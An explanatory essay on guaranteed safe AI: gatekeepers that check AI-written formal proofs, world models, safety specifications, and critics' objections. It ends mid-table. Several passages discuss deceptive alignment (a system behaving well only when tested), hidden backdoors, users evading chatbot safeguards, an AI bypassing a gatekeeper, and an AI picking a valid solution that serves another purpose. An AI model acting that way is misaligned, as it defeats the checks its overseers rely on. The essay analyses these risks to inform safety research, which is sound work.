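# Guaranteed safe AI and the case for having AI write formal proofs of safety

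## What do the advocates of guaranteed safe AI propose?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems with mathematical proof. A system may act only when a proof shows that the action meets a written safety requirement, relative to an explicit mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name. Its seventeen authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The advocates want to extend formal verification, a technique that is decades old. By 2000 engineers were routinely using automatic forms of it to check chip designs, but full proofs about large software, such as compilers and operating systems, stayed rare because they took so much expert work. The advocates expect AI to do most of that work.

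### Proofs and tests

Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written requirement in every case its model allows. A test covers only the cases somebody ran. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. For example, a function that returns the larger of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer trying a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to test them all. A proof covers every pair with two cases. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the function returns the first. Otherwise, it returns the second.

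Proofs about real programs run to thousands of lines. People write them in formal languages such as Lean or Isabelle, where each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a small trusted program called a proof checker confirms the steps. Finding such a proof can be very hard because the number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with length (with k symbols, there are k^n strings of length n). Checking a candidate proof is much faster, taking time roughly proportional to its length. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath language that can handle proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

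Only formal proofs are this easy to check. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, and people took months to verify it, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

### The record before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that runs with full privileges. Its developers proved that the C code does what an abstract specification prescribes, which rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and other bugs that hackers commonly exploit. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the design and coding at two person-years, the proof at 11 and the work on proof tools at nine, so the verification took about 20. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, says the whole project took about 25 person-years. The team produced 8,700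 lines of C, verified 7,500 of them, and wrote 200,000 lines of proof script.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, then tried the method on vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). A Red Team of professional hackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could take over a quadcopter in mid-flight, cutting off its operator and flying it themselves. Researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in languages designed for verification, and proved, among other things, that it would drop any message without valid credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks to attack the rewritten quadcopter and could not break in.

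The next round of tests included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. seL4 divided a computer into two partitions, one for verified, security-critical code and one for Linux and unverified software. This time the Red Team also received root access (full administrator control) inside the Linux partition. After six weeks, they had neither escaped the partition nor disrupted the helicopter's operation. The safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

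This is good evidence that verified isolation can hold against skilled attackers who start on the inside, but only for a limited kind of threat. The tests excluded physical attacks, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. A proof's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Fisher and colleagues cite CompCert, a verified C compiler in which random testing still found bugs. Those bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware, while the verified core had none of the errors that the same tests found in every other compiler. The HACMS properties, such as memory safety and isolation, were also ones that engineers could state exactly, unlike "do not harm people".

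Few others followed, mostly because of cost. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on a newer operating system built on seL4, puts the kernel's verification at about $350 per line of code, too much for most systems. The same paper reports that effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If that pattern held, a system with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need a hundred times the effort, or over a thousand person-years of proof. Changes also took a lot of work. Donaldson notes that when the seL4 team added one cross-cutting feature, re-verification took around a person-year.

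Automatic methods avoid hand-written proofs, but the number of states they must explore typically grows exponentially with the number of components. Few people could do the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts worldwide. They also point out that society has not traditionally held software makers responsible for flaws in their code, so few companies had reason to pay for proofs.

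### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that they expect to surpass the best humans in all areas. They start from the observation that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. Those actions pass through devices such as computers, drones and DNA synthesisers, and people can decide what these devices will do.

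The next step concerns proof. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood. A checker applies the same fixed rules to every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it and for whatever motive. So people need not trust the AI, and need not be able to follow its proof either. They have to trust the checker, which is short enough to read, and they have to understand the statement that the AI proved. (This presupposes that the underlying logic is consistent and the checker free of bugs.)

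Under the proposal, all software would come with a proof that it meets its specification, an idea George Necula introduced in the 1990s as proof-carrying code. Hardware would run only software that has such a proof. Devices that act on the physical world would check for a proof before each sensitive action and block any action that lacks one. The paper gives the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design software would not produce the virus without a proof that it was safe for humans, the synthesiser would not make its DNA, and the drones meant to disperse it would not take off. AI may write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People would control the specifications, with AI helping to make them complete.

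Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify. They acknowledge in their paper that this part of the plan is controversial. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that can be formally verified. They argue that this need not reduce performance, since the strength of neural networks lies in learning rather than in execution.

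The paper's title calls this approach the only path to controllable AGI, a much stronger claim than that proofs would help. Tegmark and Omohundro base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a sufficiently powerful and malicious AGI may well find that way.

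This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, since one could in principle check every state. But the theorem puts no limit on how long the proof might be. A safe system's shortest proof could be too long for anyone to find or store, so people could not tell from the lack of a known proof whether a system had a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that infrastructure could be safe without anyone writing down a proof, but they reply that people would then be acting on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. This reply is the more persuasive part of their case, but it concerns how people can be confident of safety and does not show that safety is unreachable by other means.

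### The 2024 definition

Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and David Dalrymple (known as davidad) discovered how similar their plans were at the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley. The subsequent joint paper by Dalrymple and colleagues defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

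One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would require the AI to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. The world model is needed because harm depends on what happens after the AI gives its output, and without one, one could verify only which outputs follow which inputs.

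Definition 3.1 of the paper sets three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible it overapproximates them, allowing for more than can really happen.

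The joint paper uses "guarantee" broadly. It can mean a proof that a violation is impossible, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or even an estimate of that probability that converges on the right answer as computation increases. The definition also allows any method of building the AI. An inscrutable neural network can qualify if the verifier can provide a guarantee about its outputs, so the proposal does not require replacing such networks with ordinary code, as Tegmark and Omohundro hope to do.

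### Why not rely on testing?

Developers now judge their models largely by evaluations, which are standard sets of tests, and by red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both methods find real problems, but argue that finding none does not show a model is safe. OpenAI examined ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer can also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger.

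Testing can produce numerical estimates of failure rates, as the paper concedes. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, although a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. But the estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars. Powerful AI will also change the conditions in which it operates. The worst case is deceptive alignment, where a system recognises the test environment and behaves well only there, so more tests of the same kind would not expose the problem.

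In *Safeguarded AI*, a funding plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) calls for a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most p from every starting condition in an infinite family. He contrasts this with an evaluation, which samples a model's answers to a finite set of prompts and estimates how often they are unsafe. Users then type other prompts, or build the model into larger programs that nobody tested.

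The joint paper also draws on the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports the call for theory more than the call for proof, because bridge engineers achieved the improvement with approximate models, safety margins and inspection, without machine-checked proofs.

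### Who the advocates are

The advocates came to the joint paper from different fields, and their contributions fit different parts of the design. Dalrymple contributed the overall arrangement. In his plan for ARIA, a "gatekeeper" stands between an AI system and the world and formally checks proofs that AI models produce.

Bengio's work concerns the world model. A system that learns a single theory from data can be confidently wrong in a new situation, so he proposes a Bayesian approach in which the system learns a probability distribution over theories and assigns some probability to every explanation that the data have not ruled out.

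On specifications, Russell aims for AI that is provably beneficial to people. The paper connects this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats a human and an AI as two players with the same goal, which only the human knows. The AI therefore has reason to ask, watch and accept correction. Sanjit Seshia, an expert in formal methods at Berkeley, stresses that it matters which level of the system is specified. Engineers can formally define what it means for a whole car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise one correctly.

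Christian Szegedy has proposed producing proofs by training AI on the whole literature of mathematics and computer science. The AI would learn to translate informal statements into a language that a proof checker can read, a task called autoformalisation, and then to prove them.

Not all of these advocates hold the stronger 2023 claim that every other approach must fail. Dalrymple and colleagues argue in their abstract that guaranteed safe AI is necessary, but in their discussion they present its approaches as a portfolio to pursue alongside evaluations and other less demanding methods, and say that it "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro also signed that paper, but this did not commit their fifteen co-authors to the 2023 claim.

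### The premise about labour

The authors do agree that strong guarantees take a great deal of human effort, and that AI could reduce it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that even for fairly simple properties of software, such guarantees impose a very high burden because they take highly specialised labour, much of which AI could do at close to expert level. Nora Ammann, another co-author, now directs ARIA's programme. In her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she treats HACMS as proof that the method works in principle, and the poor scaling of human proof effort as the problem that AI could change.

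The idea has support from people who work in ordinary software rather than AI safety. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses for language models, since the checker rejects any nonsense they produce and they have to try again. Donaldson spent twelve years on formal methods, then turned to random testing because it found real bugs in large programs. He says the leading models of late 2025 marked a step change in formal proof, and with their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, a language he had never used. He also warns that a checker will catch any error in the proof but cannot catch a mistake in the specification, a limit that applies to the whole programme.

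## Which work would AI do, and why could its proofs be trusted?

In the gatekeeper design, AI does most of the work, but people need to trust it with very little. People and AI first agree on a model and a specification. An AI then produces a solution with a proof, a proof checker checks the proof, and the gatekeeper accepts or rejects the solution. One example of this division of work, sketched by Dalrymple and colleagues, is translating C code into Rust, a newer language. C lets a program read or write outside its own data by mistake, which causes many security holes. Rust prevents most of these mistakes.

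### From specification to gatekeeper

Suppose a C function copies each incoming message into a 256-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The world model for this task is small. It states the conditions on the program's inputs and what an attacker can and cannot do. Here, an attacker might control the content and length of a message but have no other access to the computer. A proof also needs a mathematical account of how C and Rust programs behave.

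The specification requires the Rust program to be equivalent to the C program in the respects that matter and free of certain classes of vulnerability. These requirements can conflict. If the C function writes past the end of its buffer when a message has 300 bytes, a perfectly faithful translation would reproduce the vulnerability, so somebody has to decide what the new function should do with long messages. AI can help by suggesting specifications, criticising them, or finding cases where two candidates differ. But people have to decide which specification they want, and no later step will catch a wrong choice.

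Next, the AI writes the Rust function and the proof. For messages of up to 256 bytes, the proof might go byte by byte, showing that if both functions have copied the same first n bytes, they also copy the same next byte. For longer messages, it might show that the Rust function returns an error and leaves the rest of memory unchanged. Nobody needs to trust the AI at this step, and it can fail any number of times.

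The proof checker then tests every step of the proof. People still have to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, and they have to check that the AI proved the statement they asked for without adding an extra assumption. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, the community library for Lean. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

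If the proof passes, the gatekeeper lets the Rust program replace the C program. Otherwise the C program stays. At this step, people have to trust that the AI cannot bypass the gatekeeper and that the model's assumptions still hold when the program runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring for signs that the assumptions have failed and having a backup system ready to take over, since the controller of a moving car, for example, cannot just be switched off. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period at a time, so that each proof has to cover less time.

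As of 2024, researchers had managed this kind of translation only in simple cases, such as programs that compute a result and change nothing else.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
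| 3 | Fills in test templates with random values |
| 4 | Fuzzes the system: generates new inputs in response to its outputs, trying to make it fail |
| 5 | Fuzzes it while also tracking its internal states |
| 6 | Samples inputs in a way that would eventually cover all of them, given infinite time |
| 7 | Does the same, but uses internal states to search the likeliest trouble spots first |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered at any moment |
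| 9 | Establishes an upper bound on the probability of failure, which can be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They argue that only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Up to level 5, a clean result says little about inputs that nobody tried. Levels 6 and 7 promise full coverage only in the limit, so after a week of testing nobody knows how much is left. (Their own definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, since it accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit.)

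Level 8 supplies the missing number, though it may be discouraging. A year of testing the previous section's function, which compares two 64-bit numbers, would cover about one in 10^22 of the possible inputs. Level 8 is therefore useful mainly where a tool can treat huge groups of inputs as equivalent.

At level 9, the bound covers every input, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker. The case for having AI write the proofs depends on their being right, since AI now writes proofs that nobody could read in full.

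### Checking outputs instead of weights

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing library used by about a million developers, thinks no one could prove such a bound for a large neural network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he calls model weights, the numbers a network learns in training, "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round these numbers as they calculate. A proof that treats them as exact real numbers is easier to find, but it describes a different system from the one that runs.

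Omohundro replies that the gatekeeper checks an AI's outputs and never its weights, which the 2024 definition allows. In the Rust example, the proof is about one short function and would be just as good if a person had written it.

The reply works well when people can inspect the output before using it, as with a program or a chip design. It works less well for an AI that has to react within milliseconds, because each reaction would need a proof within that time. An alternative would be a proof about the controller itself, but if the controller is a large network, Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies again.

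Tegmark would still rather distil the network into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes how he and Ziming Liu trained a small neural network to add binary numbers. An automated tool then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

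Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition is unusually easy because people already know the algorithm and can say exactly what a correct answer is. He expects larger systems to be more manageable than they look, because most of a large language model's trillion or so parameters store facts, and only the small remainder would need proofs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so some tasks would still need neural networks.

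Dalrymple and colleagues point to another difficulty with extracting readable code from a network. The rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well, so it may be easier to write down the rules and check each move than to turn a network that plays well into code that people can verify. They say that which approach is easier in a given domain is an empirical question. At present, far more evidence supports checking outputs than extracting code.

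### Training a prover

In Szegedy's plan for training an AI on the mathematical literature, one system first indexes the texts. Similar language models then extract definitions and statements and translate them into a formal language. Few human-checked translations exist, so the translator also practises by translating statements into the formal language and back, then comparing the result with the original. Meanwhile, a separate model, the prover, trains on existing formal theorems.

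The two models then improve together. The translator turns an informal theorem into a formal one, and the prover tries to prove it, sometimes using the published argument as a sketch. If the checker accepts the proof, and the formal theorem is useful for proving other results in the way the original is, the system counts the translation as correct and trains the translator on it. The prover learns from its successful proofs. The system considers usefulness because a bad translation can be easy to prove. For instance, if the translator stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponent 4, the result would be much easier to prove but of little use in proofs that need the full theorem.

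Dalrymple and colleagues argued that such a prover could be fairly safe to build. It would interact only with a theorem-proving program and could only add facts to a formal library. It would process only mathematics and computer science, so it would have little information about the outside world and little scope to seek power there. They thought developers could automate much of the proof work in this way without building AI with general ability at or above human level.

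The plan was reasonable, but general-purpose models became strong provers first. An early sign came from Galois, a formal methods company. Its *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* calls it "very surprising" how well Claude Code, a general coding agent, could write such proofs. At that point Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but still needed an expert to manage the project.

By September 2026 AI needed much less help. Anthropic reported that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The system, a team of agents running a general-purpose research model, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. For comparison, Georges Gonthier's 2005 formalisation of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of its day, took about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves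 Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

Claude was formalising Wiles's published proof rather than discovering a new one, and about 2.5 million of the lines were automatically generated boilerplate. Even so, Lean checked the whole proof, which shows that software can check AI-written proofs far too long for people to read.

Specialised provers now look less necessary, and ARIA has stopped funding them. But the safety argument for a confined prover does not carry over to the models that replaced it, which know a great deal about people and computer networks. The checker is just as reliable with their proofs. What they could still do is choose, from all the solutions that satisfy a specification, one that serves some other purpose. One idea is to demand a proof that the solution is unique, which would leave the AI no choice, but sceptics doubt that this is practical for most real tasks. (Countless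 Rust programs would be equivalent to the same C program.)

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Mathematicians had stated Fermat's theorem exactly long before any AI worked on it, but ordinary software rarely comes with an exact statement of what to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, addresses this by turning existing tests into specifications.

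The tests come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each is a small program that feeds arbitrary data to a library, a package of reusable code, to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and Theorem restated what each test checks as a mathematical property of the compiled program: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small trusted core of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work succeeded for 239 test programs across 123 libraries and took a few weeks. On the verifier scale, the same requirement went from level 4 or 5 to level 9.

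Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Comparing this work with the 20 person-years spent on seL4's proof overstates Claude's achievement, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while Claude's proofs show only that a program won't crash, and such a program can still give wrong answers.

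Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, and others were logic errors. Some had gone undetected for years even though these libraries had been tested far more than most software, which supports the advocates' point about testing.

Some of the project's proofs covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format meets the published standard. Fonseca notes in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that other proofs showed, for example, that decoding encoded data gives back the original. Fonseca adds that Theorem and Anthropic proved isolation properties of a sandbox (a closed environment for running untrusted programs) built on a small teaching operating system. A gatekeeper would depend on this kind of barrier.

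The part closest to the C-to-Rust example concerned CPython, the standard program for running Python code, which is written in C. Claude wrote a Rust program that runs a subset of Python, along with a proof that it follows CPython's semantics. The researchers still relied on testing to compare the Rust program with CPython itself. They ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining differences, roughly 850, as known edge cases.

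The guarantees also cover only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, an open processor design. They don't cover hardware faults or dynamic linking, where a program loads shared code as it starts. They apply only to the tested entry points, so a library may have bugs elsewhere. Some proofs hold only for code that Claude had first patched, so they don't help users of the unpatched versions. The figure of 123 counts only successes, and Claude failed to prove some other targets. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the failures, the proofs for targets that needed no changes, and previously unpublished components that the proofs rely on, and has invited others to check them.

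Working with compiled programs means nobody has to trust the compiler, which is a large advantage. But it also ties each proof to one kind of processor, and RISC-V is much less common than x86, the design in most PCs and servers. A week later, the security company Zellic announced a proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) credits a combination of frontier models and expert guidance, and believes the proof is the first of its kind to be published. This is encouraging because x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V, though the proof covers one program rather than 239.

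Fonseca, a programming languages researcher, writes that until a few months earlier very few people had the expertise and time to verify a large open-source project, and that AI's "superhuman ability to generate proofs" has changed this. Fonseca also thinks subsidised prices currently make such experiments unusually cheap, and that cheaper, less thorough methods may become attractive again if prices rise.

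Even Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, although he does not think it can replace other work on AI safety. People disagree about how much such a proof establishes. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how they could prove something about a program, and now ask what there is to prove about it. One Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise part of the company's own software in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run does not yet show the code is correct. In their view, now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions.

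## Can AI-written models and specifications capture the real world?

AI-written proofs have so far mostly concerned mathematics and programs, whose rules people wrote down. A proof that an AI system will not hurt anyone also needs a model of things nobody designed, such as cells, weather and human behaviour. AI can help write the model and the safety requirement, but a proof checker cannot verify that either matches the real world.

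### Writing a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None: the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it takes established scientific models seriously |
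| 3 | Probabilistic causal models, perhaps written with AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits a requirement like "return the larger of two numbers", which does not depend on what the world is like, but it cannot work for "injure nobody", because any action would injure somebody in some possible world. One system can mix levels, using strict models of its own sensors and looser models of the people around it.

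Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemics. This may be too much work for an economy or an ecosystem, but a language model could write these models as probabilistic programs, which draw some values at random so that many runs give a distribution of outcomes. A program for a delivery robot might draw the number of people in a corridor and the speed of each. An expert auditing it could object to a line that caps walking speed at two metres per second, because children run. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this method to reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result, and they name predictive accuracy as a main challenge.

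The need to audit models limits how much labour AI can save. Someone has to read an AI-written model, though not an AI-written proof, because a mistake or deliberate distortion in the model would carry over into every proof that uses it. Ammann therefore wants AI to assist experts, who could still check the whole model, rather than automate modelling fully.

Bengio's approach learns from data instead. It estimates P(T | D), the probability of each theory T given the data D. Suppose two theories fit all the data on a new drug equally well, but only one predicts that high doses are toxic. A system that keeps both theories and gives the one predicting toxicity a probability of 5% will reject a high dose if the specification allows at most a 1% risk.

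Computing these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers approximate them. One method trains a neural network to propose theories roughly in proportion to their probability. Another keeps a population of candidate theories and reweights them as data arrive. Both become more accurate with more computation, so a developer could keep improving the estimates while the system runs. But neither can help if the system cannot express the true theory.

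### How errors add up

A world model should include an estimate of its own unreliability, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how that unreliability weakens a safety guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that an AI's policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.90 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000.

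A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. Being 99% sure of safety for a full day, or 864,000 steps, would require an ε of about one in 86 million.

The formula is pessimistic because an error in the model may not hurt anyone. But it also makes the optimistic assumption that, if the model has been right so far, the chance of an error at the next step is below ε. If we know only the average chance of an error at each step, and errors may be linked in any way, the guaranteed probability of no error in n steps is only 1 − nε. That is still 0.90 for 100 steps, but zero for 1,000.

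The paper does not say who would estimate ε. If people estimate it by watching the system, they are relying on testing again. A common rule of thumb requires about 3/ε steps without an error for 95% confidence. For the one-day guarantee, that would take ten months of flawless operation under unchanged conditions. ε may also not be a fixed number. An AI that searches widely for plans that the model rates as safe will tend to find places where the model is wrong, so an error rate measured during ordinary operation could be far too low.

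### Is a rough model enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can model the relevant parts of the world well enough for strong guarantees. They cite the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers formally verified part of the landing computer's design. This covered only design errors, and the landing could still have failed for many other reasons. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

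Biology looks even harder. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately minimal cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Running a simulation also requires data on its starting state. When scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

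In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that advocates of guaranteed safe AI have only replaced the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers in their 2024 paper. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can dispute them. I find no good reply to this in the critics' case, though it supports writing models down more than calling the result a guarantee. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI carrying out an attack needs to predict the results of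 only one plan and can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every plan the AI might try.

Ammann's main reply is that the model can be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so it doesn't have to be precise. If a tank is safe up to 80°C, the model doesn't have to predict its exact temperature, as long as it correctly shows that the temperature stays below 50°C. The same idea covers Knightian uncertainty, where people cannot put a single probability on what will happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model would define what a pedestrian might do, such as walk in any direction at up to three metres per second, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe in every case.

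The danger is that the model allows so many possibilities that no useful action can be proved safe. If a pedestrian might sprint in any direction at any moment, a car on a busy street is provably safe only when parked. The calculation itself can also make bounds too loose. In the discussion of *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term puts it between −1 and 1, because it doesn't account for both terms being the same number. Splitting the range in half narrows the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5, but requires doing the calculation twice.

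Omohundro expects AI provers to find much tighter bounds by using cleverer methods. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it is absurd to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible for the systems that matter. Existing successes support the advocates only in limited domains, where a few physical quantities describe most of what matters. For example, engineers can prove that a drone stays within a safe region or that a robot avoids collisions. Nobody has shown anything comparable for an AI acting freely among people.

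### Monitors and backup controllers

Ammann also proposes verifying less at a time. In one design, an advanced AI controls the system, and a simpler backup controller can bring the system to safety. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still take over after the next step or two.

A drone flying towards a wall at ten metres per second needs ten metres to stop if its backup can brake at five metres per second squared. At ten steps a second, the drone covers one metre per step, so the backup must take over when the wall is 11 metres away. Until then, the AI can fly the drone in any way, and nobody has to predict what it will do.

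This still depends on the braking figure. If a tailwind reduces braking to four metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall. A runtime monitor is meant to catch such errors by comparing the drone's actual behaviour with the model's predictions. If the drone slows down less than expected in ordinary flight, the monitor switches it to a more cautious mode before it gets near a wall.

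Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but points out that it would be useless if people really had a guarantee. The advocates can answer that the proof holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. That design is sensible and familiar in safety engineering, but it gives a much weaker assurance than the word "guaranteed" suggests. A monitor also helps only if it detects the error in time for the backup controller to prevent the harm, and no controller can recall a virus that has already spread.

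A capable adversary may also attack below the level that the model describes. In the same discussion, Omohundro cites Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. Repeatedly reading certain rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows, so an attacker can defeat software that is correct only if memory keeps its contents. He suggests extending the formal model to the electromagnetic behaviour of the chip. This might well stop Rowhammer, but it shows how an adversary can force modellers to add more physical detail.

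One project that Goldhaber and Omohundro propose would test the approach on a mechanical lock, with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that this would not happen, and a co-author of the 2024 paper accepted. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, at the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design with such a proof, or there are fewer than three physical copies. He loses if experts make credible attempts to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and fail. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts may study it beforehand.

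About six months later, his opponent put the chance of winning below 10%, close to the 9% at which the bet breaks even, because no relevant project had started. That estimate reflects how few people were working on physical systems more than whether such a lock is possible. But the two sides also left disputes to an arbiter, and one participant in the discussion said that defining "pick a lock" was a large part of the difficulty.

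### The dispute over DNA

DNA synthesis is a harder test, and the two sides have often argued about different proposals. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted design software to produce only what was "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that the machine must prove each sequence harmless. He called that "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

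Omohundro replied that they had not meant this. He said a biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others. The 2023 paper's wording partly supports both men. Hatfield-Dodds's reading fits what the paper requires of the design software, but the paper doesn't specify what the proof must show for the synthesis machines.

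Dalrymple and colleagues describe a modest guarantee, that a machine cannot make certain pathogens, and an ambitious one that bounds the risk of any sequence. Ammann has proposed something in between. She argues that one could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole body. It would be enough to pair each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. On her argument, if no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone.

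| Proposal | What a proof would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
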